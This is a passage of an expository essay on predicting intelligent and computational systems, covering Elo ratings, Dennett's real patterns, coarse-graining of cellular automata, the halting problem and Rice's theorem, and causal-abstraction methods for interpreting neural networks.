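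In a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky explains that the moves must remain uncertain because anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well. Shannon had already noticed this about the designers of chess programs. Yudkowsky later called this kind of uncertainty about a more intelligent agent "Vingean", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that puts numbers on such predictions. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

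expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Every 400 points added to a player's rating lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. A lead of 400 points makes the ratio 10 to 1, which could mean ten wins and one loss in eleven games, or nine wins and two draws. A lead of 800 points makes it 100 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between the players' ratings, which come from the results of earlier games, so it doesn't predict individual moves, and someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can use it as well as a grandmaster can.

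To predict the result, the spectator needs to know what the players are trying to do. A grandmaster might be rated 2,000 points above her six-year-old nephew, which gives her an expected score of 0.99999, but she may lose every game on purpose if she wants him to enjoy the afternoon.

The spectator also needs reason to think that the stronger player is competent in this setting. A version of Shannon's machine with no random element might earn a high rating against opponents who had never met it, but it would still lose to an opponent who kept repeating a winning line. Its rating is very poor evidence about how it will do against that opponent, even though it is good evidence about new opponents of the usual kind.

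Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that he can predict an outcome "without being able to predict any of the intermediate steps". His remark appears in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, where a reader objects that coins are predictable in the same way, though they are presumably not intelligent optimisers. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will almost certainly be between 450 and 550.

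The objection is correct that a predictable result doesn't show that anything is aiming at it. One difference between systems that aim at a result and systems that don't is how they respond to interference. If a cheat places the coin heads up for the first 200 of the thousand tosses, the expected number of heads rises from 500 to 600, because the later tosses don't make up for the earlier ones. If an organiser makes a strong chess program start with a slightly inferior opening, the program chooses different moves afterwards and will probably still beat a weak opponent.

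Gravity is a harder case, because a ball rolling downhill will go round some obstacles. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* suggests that the ball "wants" to minimise its potential energy, but adds that it may get stuck before reaching the lowest point. To get out of a hollow, the ball would first have to go up. A good chess program can do the equivalent by giving up its queen to force checkmate a few moves later.

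### Patterns that are worth their errors

An intentional prediction leaves out most of the detail and is sometimes wrong, but *Real Patterns* explains why it may still be better than an exact one. Dennett uses pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black and so on, which produces five black bars. A program then adds errors at random.

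The most direct way to send such a picture is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. A shorter way is to send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list takes 2,250 bits, more than the whole picture, but a code that exploits how most dots follow the rule needs only about 730. If half the dots are wrong, no code based on the bars saves anything, and nobody looking at the picture would see any bars.

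Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author later derived a more formal criterion from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

If the recipient doesn't care which dots are wrong, "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is enough, and it is much shorter than any exact description. A rough description like this is also enough to make money by betting. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones takes to be noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his pattern takes much longer to calculate.

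Suppose Jones is right two times out of three and each bet wins or loses a dollar. He makes 33 cents per bet on average, while Brown makes 90 cents. Jones will still earn more on average if he can place at least three bets for each one Brown places. If a single wrong bet could ruin them, Brown's method would be the better choice. Engineers also give up some accuracy for speed when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, because the errors are tiny and the calculations are much easier.

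The savings can be far greater in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours among the eight around it will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two will stay as it is, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every future state perfectly.

Some groups of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an *eater* can destroy a glider in four steps and repair itself. An observer who knows this can predict what will happen without checking every cell, provided that no stray debris gets in the way. Such objects can be combined to build a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would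 need about 10 trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres across.

Predicting the machine's next chess move from the rule for cells would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which would take roughly thirty billion years at one cell per second. A chess player who knew how to read the display could make a reasonable guess within a minute by looking for a good move. She would be wrong if the chess program played badly, or if debris had damaged the machine.

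### Whether the goals are only a useful fiction

Stich reads Dennett as an instrumentalist, someone who treats beliefs and desires as convenient tools for prediction and not as real things inside people. Stich has good evidence, since Dennett had once described beliefs and desires as "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus". By 1991 Dennett was calling his view "mild realism" and comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but engineers use it to predict whether the object will tip over. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless for prediction.

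Successful bets may be a better reason to call a pattern real than usefulness alone, because people also find astrology useful. People who bet that a hungry mouse will go to the cheese, or that Mr. Gardner will come home with his boss, would do well. Dennett points out that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers claim to see, though some have by selling them to others.

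The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more difficult objection. The Martian who can calculate every particle doesn't need to credit humans with beliefs, so perhaps humans have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited intelligence. In *True Believers*, Dennett answers that the Martian would be missing an objective fact about the market. Suppose he predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as she orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. He could still fail to notice that she could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with much the same effect on the market.

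The reply is convincing within limits, though a patient enough Martian could discover the fact by calculation. He could work out what would have happened if the broker had used another finger or telephone, and then group all the movements that led to the same result. But that group would be what humans call "ordering 500 shares", whatever he named it, so the pattern doesn't depend on human limitations.

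More than one such pattern may fit the same person. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different theories of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. They agree about most of what she will do but sometimes disagree, for instance about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. They are right about equally often, and each attributes his errors to noise. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. He says this is rarely a practical problem with human beings, because they do so many different things that two very different theories are unlikely to fit equally well.

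A good theory of what someone believes and wants also doesn't specify how she works internally. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary. Sally's program gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them differently. If Mary wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, an observer can predict from that belief and desire that all three will go to the kitchen. The observer would have to look at Sally's program to predict how long she will hesitate before getting up.

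## When a simpler description predicts well

Hofstadter thinks that high-level models usually give up exact prediction for simplicity. In "Levels of Description, and Computer Systems", a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he gives the example of a person who tells a joke and expects the listeners to laugh or keep quiet, but not to climb the nearest flagpole. Nobody could work out the reaction from the listeners' particles, so people use much simpler models of each other, which give a range of likely reactions and rough probabilities.

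Some simple descriptions predict almost as well as detailed ones. An engineer who heats a sealed tank of air from 300 to 330 kelvin can predict that the pressure will rise by about 10% without knowing where any of the molecules are.

### Small events that cancel out or grow

Hofstadter compares a gas with a pinball machine. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their collisions with the walls average out to a steady pressure. In a pinball machine, a tiny difference in the ball's path changes the angle at which it hits the first post, and each bounce makes the difference larger. If each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's direction by ten, an error of a millionth of a degree grows to a full degree after six bounces, which may be enough to send the ball to the other side of the next post.

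A computer combines averaging with sensitivity to small details. The current in a wire obeys a simple law because the random motions of billions of electrons cancel out. But a single bit can change the printed result. For example, one bit in the first rule of the factorial program determines whether it prints 24 or 0 for four guests.

Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but that digital computers don't have this sensitivity. He argued that if we know a computer's state reasonably accurately at one moment, we can know it reasonably accurately any number of steps later.

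Turing and Hofstadter are both right, because Turing meant small errors in measuring the machine and Hofstadter meant changes to its bits. Suppose a circuit turns 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s, where a voltage below 1 volt counts as 0 and one above 4 volts counts as 1. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.6 volts both produce an output above 4 volts, so the difference between them has no further effect. But a disturbance large enough to flip a bit may change everything the program does afterwards.

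### The condition for an exact simple law

The circuit's designer has built it so that we can predict later 0s and 1s from earlier ones without measuring the voltages. This is an example of successful *coarse-graining*, which means grouping many detailed states into one state of a simpler description.

The simpler description has its own deterministic law if states in the same group always move to states that are also in the same group. In symbols, let f(x) be the state that follows x, and let P(x) be the group that x belongs to. For all states x and y,

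if P(x) = P(y), then P(f(x)) = P(f(y)).

A machine has four states and always goes from a to c, from b to d, from c to a and from d to b. Group A contains a and b, and group B contains c and d. A always leads to B and B always leads to A, so an observer who knows only the current group can predict every later one. If the machine went from b to a instead of to d, A would lead to B from state a but to A from state b. The table also includes a machine with both this change and another, which is that it goes from c to d instead of to a.

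| Rules | States, starting from d | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| a→c, b→d, c→a, d→b | d, b, d, b, d, b | B, A, B, A, B, A |
| a→c, b→a, c→a, d→b | d, b, a, c, a, c | B, A, A, B, A, B |
| a→c, b→a, c→d, d→b | d, b, a, c, d, b | B, A, A, B, B, A |

If the machine in the top row starts in a or c, it will never be in b or d, so its later states always depend on where it started. The condition therefore allows small differences to persist, as long as they never affect which group comes next.

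In the second row, every detailed step is still fixed, but the group A no longer determines what follows it. An observer might give a and b equal chances and predict B half the time. This would be a bad estimate after two steps, because nothing leads to d and only d leads to b, so the machine then alternates between a and c.

In the last row, A leads sometimes to A and sometimes to B for as long as the machine runs. But an observer who remembers one earlier group can predict the next group perfectly, because it is always the opposite of the group before the current one. Whether the machine is predictable in terms of A and B therefore depends on how much of its past the observer knows.

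Chess programs can differ in the same way. The position on the board alone determines the next move of Shannon's basic machine, but Stockfish's move can also depend on what it has stored from earlier searches.

### Christian List on free will

The philosopher Christian List uses different levels of description to defend free will. LSE's *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2015), a summary of his argument for general readers, illustrates these levels with a cheese sandwich. At the human level, someone is hungry, likes bread and cheese, and puts the cheese between two slices of bread. Another description of the same event may have no words for cheese, bread or hunger.

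*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2012) responds to an argument with two premises. The first is that a free action requires that the agent could have done otherwise, and the second is that determinism implies that nobody can do otherwise. List accepts the first and rejects the second. If physics is deterministic, the complete physical state of the world allows only one future. But a coarser description of a person and her surroundings may fit several physical states with different futures. List calls the alternatives this leaves open to her "agentially possible", and he argues that determinism can be true at the physical level and false at the level of agents.

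Other philosophers have tried to save free will by weakening what "could have done otherwise" means. Some take it to mean that the person would have succeeded if she had tried. List objects that someone with a deep obsession could pass this test even if she were psychologically incapable of trying anything else. Others require only a general disposition to do otherwise. A pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata perfectly still has the disposition to play it well when he freezes at an audition, but he can't play it well there. List wants doing otherwise to be a real possibility in the person's actual situation.

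The second machine in the table can illustrate his idea. Let A mean "hungry, with bread and cheese to hand" and B mean "eating a sandwich". A person in state a starts eating next, while a person in state b is still hungry a moment later. Description A is true of both, so it doesn't settle which will happen.

List argues that agential possibility is as scientifically respectable as beliefs and desires, because our best theories of human behaviour rely on all of them. On this view, people have free will only if the grouping condition fails for them. If psychologists discovered laws by which every action followed from a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances, there would be no alternatives at the level of agents either. List accepts that new science could force him to give up his view. The condition also fails for a four-state machine that nobody would credit with free will, but this is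 no objection to List, because he treats the possibility of doing otherwise as necessary for free will but not sufficient.

List said that critics could refute him by showing that physical determinism rules out alternatives at the level of agents. Gebharter (2019) tries to do this in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* with a simple probabilistic model whose assumptions, he says, List must accept. Another paper, *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, uses an imaginary "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information matters to what an agent can do.

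The sandwich example shows why someone might think so. An observer who learned that the hungry person was in state b would know that she wasn't about to eat. List could reply that this observer is no longer describing her as an agent. That is a good reply about prediction, because someone who knew only about her hunger and the food could at best give odds on whether she would eat. It is less convincing about what she could have done, because she is in state b however anyone describes her.

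### The halting problem

Someone who knows a machine's complete mechanical description doesn't have to guess between a and b, but may still have no general way to work out what the machine will eventually do.

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. The proof that no algorithm solves it goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing. Suppose someone claims that a program H solves it. We can then use H to build another program, called Contrary. When Contrary receives the text of a program, it runs H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about Contrary.

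A particular program may still be easy to analyse. The factorial program, given enough memory, stops for every whole number from 0 upwards and never stops for −1. Other short programs are much harder. One takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 it takes 10 steps and from 28 it takes 18, but from 27 it takes 111. The Collatz conjecture is that this program stops for every starting number, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove it.

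The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no further input has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer could therefore find out whether a program stops by waiting for one or the other. But Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer at about 10^50,000, so the wait could be too long to be practical. In practice, people often only need to know whether a program will stop within, say, a million steps, and they can find out by running it for that many.

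### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result, known as Rice's theorem. It concerns properties that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always decide whether a given program computes factorials correctly. For any program p and input x, we can build a new program that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then computes the factorial of a number the user enters. The new program computes factorials correctly exactly when p stops on x, because otherwise it never reaches the factorial. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so any real checker must fail for some programs.

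The same trick works for a safety property such as "never prints a number above 100". The customer's program now runs p on x and then prints 101, so it is safe exactly when p runs forever on x.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. A proof about one program, like the earlier proof for factorials, doesn't need such a method, so we can still prove some programs safe, though people sometimes take the theorem to mean that we can't. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to whether it finishes within a thousand steps.

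A checker can also avoid mistakes by giving no verdict on difficult cases. For example, it could approve only programs in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions and no part of the program calls itself. All such programs stop. The checker would also leave many harmless programs unapproved, but a programmer who wants approval can write her program in the permitted form.

### Computational irreducibility

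A program may be certain to stop and still take a very long time to predict. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict its state drastically faster than running it. Finding the state after a million steps then requires running all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of work.

Many of Wolfram's examples are *elementary cellular automata*, which are simpler than the Game of Life. They have a single row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

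Rule 128 makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A run of 1,000 black cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, so it can be predicted to disappear after 500 steps. Other rules, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random. Wolfram suggested, based on computer experiments, that most of the complicated rules are irreducible, and that irreducible systems in nature explain why complex systems are so hard to model.

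This is a largely unproven hypothesis. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the definition is also rather loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare the speeds of different kinds of computer. An observer with a faster machine can still predict an irreducible system by running a copy of it. A rule can also be irreducible in general but trivial from some starting points. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation, but a row that starts completely white stays white.

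Irreducibility also concerns the exact state of every cell, which is far more than most observers want to know.

### Simplifying the elementary automata

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how much difference a simpler description makes to prediction. They published their first results in 2004 in a short paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and a longer account in 2006.

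They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells and looked at it only once every N steps. They tried to sort the possible blocks into groups so that the groups of three neighbouring blocks always determined the middle block's next group. This is the grouping condition applied to three blocks at a time. When a grouping met this condition, each group became a colour in a new, coarser automaton whose predictions were always correct. Otherwise, they tried another grouping or another block size.

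The search grows rapidly with block size. There are 14 ways to sort blocks of two cells into two colours, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five, not counting the two ways that give every block the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour grouping for blocks of up to four cells. They also looked for groupings with more colours by merging two blocks and then any others that the condition required.

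Rule 146 is one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's best examples. It makes a cell black if the cell and its neighbours are all black, or if one neighbour is black and the cell and its other neighbour are white. Its pattern looks random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three, counted a block as black only if all three cells were black, and found that the blocks follow rule 128 exactly.

This can be checked by hand. Under rule 146, two neighbouring cells both become black only if they and the cells on either side were all black, or were black, white, white, black. In the second case, the cells on either side of the new black pair always become white. So three cells in a row can be black only if the five cells centred on them were black one step earlier. Three steps earlier, all nine cells in the block and its two neighbouring blocks must have been black, which is what rule 128 requires.

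An observer who tracks only the solid black regions in rule 146 can predict exactly how they shrink. For example, a run of 1,000 black blocks of three cells each, with no black block on either side, will be gone after 1,500 steps. The observer cannot predict what the surrounding cells will look like by then. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that small changes to the starting row can spread through rule 146's detailed pattern without limit. Such a change never affects the coarse description if none of the changed blocks was completely black before or after it.

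Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays where it is. A coarser automaton, with blocks of two cells and three colours, shows empty road, freely flowing traffic and traffic jams, though it is somewhat inaccurate at the edges of the jams. It doesn't track individual cars, but it shows roughly what a driver would want to know about the road.

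### How many rules they could simplify

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simplification for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them made by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. The method can therefore fail even on rules that produce fairly regular patterns, as rule 154 and its variants do.

The researchers suspected that a lack of computing power caused the failures. Song and Grochow later wrote a much faster search, which abandons a partial grouping as soon as it breaks the condition (*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, 2020). They estimated that the older method would have needed about 10²⁷ years to search blocks of seven cells, even at a thousand steps per second. Their program did it on an ordinary laptop. It found 56 new simplifications of one elementary rule by another, all with blocks of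 five or six cells, but none for the 16 difficult rules. They knew of no way to prove that a rule can't be simplified at any block size, so it remained open whether those 16 could be.

An observer learns very little from some of the simplifications, so the figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds. In the second four-state machine, for example, no state leads to d. If one group contains a, b and c and the other contains only d, the machine always moves to the larger group. This law is exact, but it predicts only that the machine will never return to d.

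The same thing happened with rule 110, which according to Israeli and Goldenfeld was the only elementary rule that had been proven irreducible. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can be present at the start but never appears later. They put this sequence in one group and all other blocks of five cells in another, and the resulting automaton turned all white after one step. They called this prediction trivial. Their other simplifications of rule 110 lost very little information. With blocks of twelve cells, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks from the description, but the result was still as hard to predict in the long run.

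Israeli and Goldenfeld got a more interesting result with another automaton that can carry out any computation. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed it with 14 possible states per cell and left part of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by making cells keep their state in the unspecified cases. They could then describe the automaton with a four-state one in which nothing ever changes. The simpler automaton represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

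They also pointed out that one can deliberately build an irreducible system with a predictable part. For example, each cell could hold a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. An observer who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. The example is artificial, but it refutes the idea that an irreducible system must be unpredictable in every respect.

Simplifications were far more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules could be simplified, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen automata with four colours. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute this to rules for blocks being much less complicated than they look. Writing out a rule for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but the 8 bits of the original rule determine them all. They conjectured that this regularity makes groupings easier to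 find as blocks get larger. Their experiments with random rules supported the conjecture, but they did not have a proof.

Their test was also very strict, because a grouping failed if it gave even one wrong answer. Even if Rule 30 has no simple description that is always right, it may have a useful one that is usually right, like the noisy patterns in Dennett's "Real Patterns". An observer can choose which details to ignore, but the rule determines how well the remaining description predicts.

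### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She said it had no pretensions to originate anything, and "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted by Turing). The physicist Douglas Hartree later said this doesn't rule out building a machine that thinks for itself. Turing agreed, and thought Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could think for itself.

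Turing considered a version of Ada Lovelace's objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it in a hurry and made mistakes. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, and forget by the time of the experiment that he had only assumed it.

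Turing was making a serious point, though this may sound like a joke at his own expense. People who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, the programmer who wrote the short Collatz program would know at once that it takes 111 steps from 27.

Hofstadter gives a similar answer to the saying that computers only do what you tell them to do. The programmer doesn't know in advance all the consequences of her instructions. If she writes a program to calculate the first million digits of pi, she knows it will print the digits of pi, but she probably can't say what the last one will be.

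Some results don't correspond to any particular instruction, even when programmers have specified every step the machine takes. Hofstadter describes a computer that worked well with up to about 35 simultaneous users, then suddenly became very slow. He jokingly suggested finding where the operating system stored the number 35 and changing it to 60. There was no such place, because the limit resulted from how all the parts of the system worked together.

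Prediction is much harder for an observer who hasn't seen the program. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. Turing could have predicted the answer himself by working through the program with pencil and paper, though presumably more slowly than the computer.

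## What makes a description true of a machine

Turing knew which procedure the Manchester computer was following because he had written it. Nobody wrote a program for the brain, and the people who train a neural network don't choose the steps it uses. When someone claims that such a system follows a certain procedure or pursues a certain goal, some fact about the system should make the claim true or false, but it is surprisingly hard to say which fact.

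### A stone that runs a program

Suppose a program for a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red, one step per minute. A stone in the morning sun gets slightly warmer every minute, so it is never in the same physical state twice. Somebody records four of its states, one minute apart, and writes a dictionary in which the first means "red", the second "green", the third "amber" and the fourth "red" again. Under this dictionary, the stone has run the traffic-light program. Under a different dictionary, the same four states are the first four steps of a chess program.

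Putnam argued along these lines in 1988, as did the philosopher John Searle in 1992. Searle said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a wall has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) attribute an even earlier version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If any mapping from physical states to program states is enough for something to run a program, then "the brain runs a program" is true but tells us nothing about brains, since it is also true of stones.

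The dictionary fits because somebody chose it after seeing what the stone did, just as a belief and a desire chosen that way can fit Dennett's lectern. Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also hold for states the object could have been in. A real traffic light may have a pedestrian button, and its program determines what happens if someone presses it while the light is green, even on a day when nobody does. The dictionary contains nothing about buttons, and if a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the stone would have entered a state that isn't in the dictionary.

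Chalmers also required the mapping to respect the program's parts. Suppose the traffic-light program stores the current colour and the number of waiting cars. One part of the stone would have to stand for the colour and another for the number of cars, and a change in the second would have to affect how long the first stays the same. The dictionary gives a meaning only to the stone's state as a whole, so it doesn't identify any such parts.

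McCarthy had another reason for doubting such readings, even before Putnam and Searle published theirs. Dennett had imagined someone interpreting an infant's activities as proofs of theorems in arithmetic. In *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines*, McCarthy calls the probability of this "incredibly low", for "cryptographic reasons" that he had explained elsewhere. These were presumably the same reasons codebreakers can trust a solution once they have found one.

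Suppose an object gives off 1,000 yes-or-no signals, and someone claims that a 50-bit key translates them into the 1,000 answers of a certain program. There are 2⁵⁰ such keys. If the signals were random and unrelated to the program, each key would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of getting every answer right, so the chance that any key would work is at most one in 2⁹⁵⁰. A match with such a short key is therefore overwhelming evidence of a real connection. But a 1,000-bit key can turn any signals into any answers, because it can list which signals to reverse. The stone's dictionary is like the long key, because it needs a new entry for every minute and is therefore as long as the record it translates.

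### Swapping a number inside a machine

Chalmers's requirement suggests an experiment in which we change one part of a running machine and check whether the rest responds as it would if the description were true. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed this idea into a theory called *causal abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues use to define what it means for a system to carry out a procedure.

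Suppose a machine adds three numbers x, y and z, which it keeps in boxes 1, 2 and 3. In Shannon's notation, its program has two orders:

A 1, 2, 4

A 4, 3, 5

The first order puts x + y in box 4, and the second adds z and puts the total in box 5. We want to test the description that the machine first forms S = x + y and then adds z to S.

1. Run the machine on (4, 5, 6) and copy the number in box 4, which is 9.
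2. Run it on (1, 2, 3) and stop after the first order, when box 4 contains 3.
3. Replace the 3 with the 9 and let the machine finish.

The description predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The machine normally prints 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6), so an output of 12 would give us information we couldn't get by watching it add. A machine that added y and z first, and then x, would print the same total for every input.

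However, this swap doesn't rule out that alternative, because y + z is 11 for (4, 5, 6), and inserting 11 into the run on (1, 2, 3) also gives 1 + 11 = 12. The table shows what different hypotheses about box 4 predict for this swap and for another one.

| What box 4 holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | After a swap from (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
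| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |

The machine in the example prints 12 both times. Experimenters usually try many pairs of inputs, because a wrong description may pass one test by luck.

The general definition compares a detailed model L of the machine with a simpler model H. Let τ translate the states of L into states of H, and let ω translate changes to L into changes to H. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every change i that ω covers,

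τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

In other words, we can either change the detailed machine, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change and run the simple machine, and we get the same answer. The grouping condition for cellular automata is similar but applies only to systems that nobody interferes with.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation can hold without identifying which part of the machine holds S. A stricter definition, called *constructive abstraction*, also requires each variable in the simple model to have its own set of parts in the detailed one. The adding machine meets this definition, with box 4 as the part for S.

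Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that a part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. Box 4 meets all three. It normally contains x + y, the second order uses that value, and during the swap the box contains 9 although x + y is 3.

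### When no single part holds the value

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A pair of diamonds is like a pair of smiling faces, and a diamond with a square is like a smiling face with a frowning one. An obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

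In a network built by hand for this task, two neurons can hold the result of whether the first pair of objects match. If a and b are the numbers for the two objects, one neuron computes a − b and the other b − a, and each outputs 0 instead of a negative number. Their outputs are equal exactly when the objects match, so a swap that replaces both outputs replaces the answer to "is the first pair the same?"

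Results are harder to separate in networks that learn the task from examples. Researchers couldn't find any set of neurons in a trained network that held just one of the results. They found the results only when they allowed for them to be mixed together.

A variant of the adding machine shows how mixing works. It keeps S − z in box 4 and adds z twice at the end. It still adds correctly. For (1, 2, 3), box 4 contains 0 and the total is 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. For (4, 5, 6), box 4 contains 3. If we copy that 3 into the run on (1, 2, 3), the machine prints 9 instead of the 12 that S = 9 should give. To insert S = 9, we have to put 9 − 3 = 6 in box 4, and the machine then prints 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. So the machine does contain S, but an experimenter has to know how to combine box 3 with box 4 to read or change it.

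In the trained network, the translation was a rotation, which treats the numbers in a layer as coordinates of a point and measures the point along new axes. A method called *distributed alignment search* searches for suitable axes automatically. It carries out many swaps, compares the outputs with the procedure's predictions, and adjusts the axes to reduce the errors. Researchers then report how often the predictions are right for swaps they didn't use in the search.

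### When the translation does the work

Geiger and colleagues count a system as carrying out a procedure if the procedure is a constructive abstraction of the system after some suitable translation. This definition doesn't specify which translations are suitable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test becomes worthless if experimenters may use any reversible translation, because any network that performs a task then passes the test for any procedure that performs the same task.

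The proof also assumes that the possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. Each layer must preserve all the information in the input, and for every output there must be some setting of each layer that produces it. The network must have enough neurons and layers to match the procedure's steps. The paper argues that these assumptions are roughly true of ordinary networks.

Suppose a network adds x, y and z without ever computing x + y. An experimenter claims that it does compute this sum, S, and inserts the S from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The numbers inside the network still determine both inputs, so a complicated translation can keep track of them. The translation can also make the swap produce a combination that never occurs in a normal run, and can map that combination to any state of the network, including one that makes it print 12. The translation then does the addition,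 and the network only has to be able to print 12.

Sutter and colleagues found that this could happen in practice. They gave small language models, which are neural networks that predict text, sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The procedure they tested checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. The two smallest models never learned the task, but complicated translations still matched the procedure to them. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random settings.

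Rotations did much worse on untrained models and came close to a perfect score only once the largest model was fully trained. This suggests that rotations were detecting something the model had learned, though the researchers admit they can't justify this intuition formally. When they tested one of the complicated translations on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low.

Geiger and colleagues call the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because it applies to mappings that satisfy a causal requirement like Chalmers's. They accept its conclusion and are willing to say that a network carries out a procedure if a translation, however strange, lets experimenters control the network exactly as the procedure specifies. But they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation.

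Their reason is that people usually want to know what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If we say that she compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect her to manage arrows pointing up and down too, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was doing something narrower. A translation fitted to one list of names, or one set of pictures, gives us no reason to expect anything about arrows. They cite 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which using simple translations to find a procedure's variables inside a language model helped predict whether the model would answer new versions of a question correctly.

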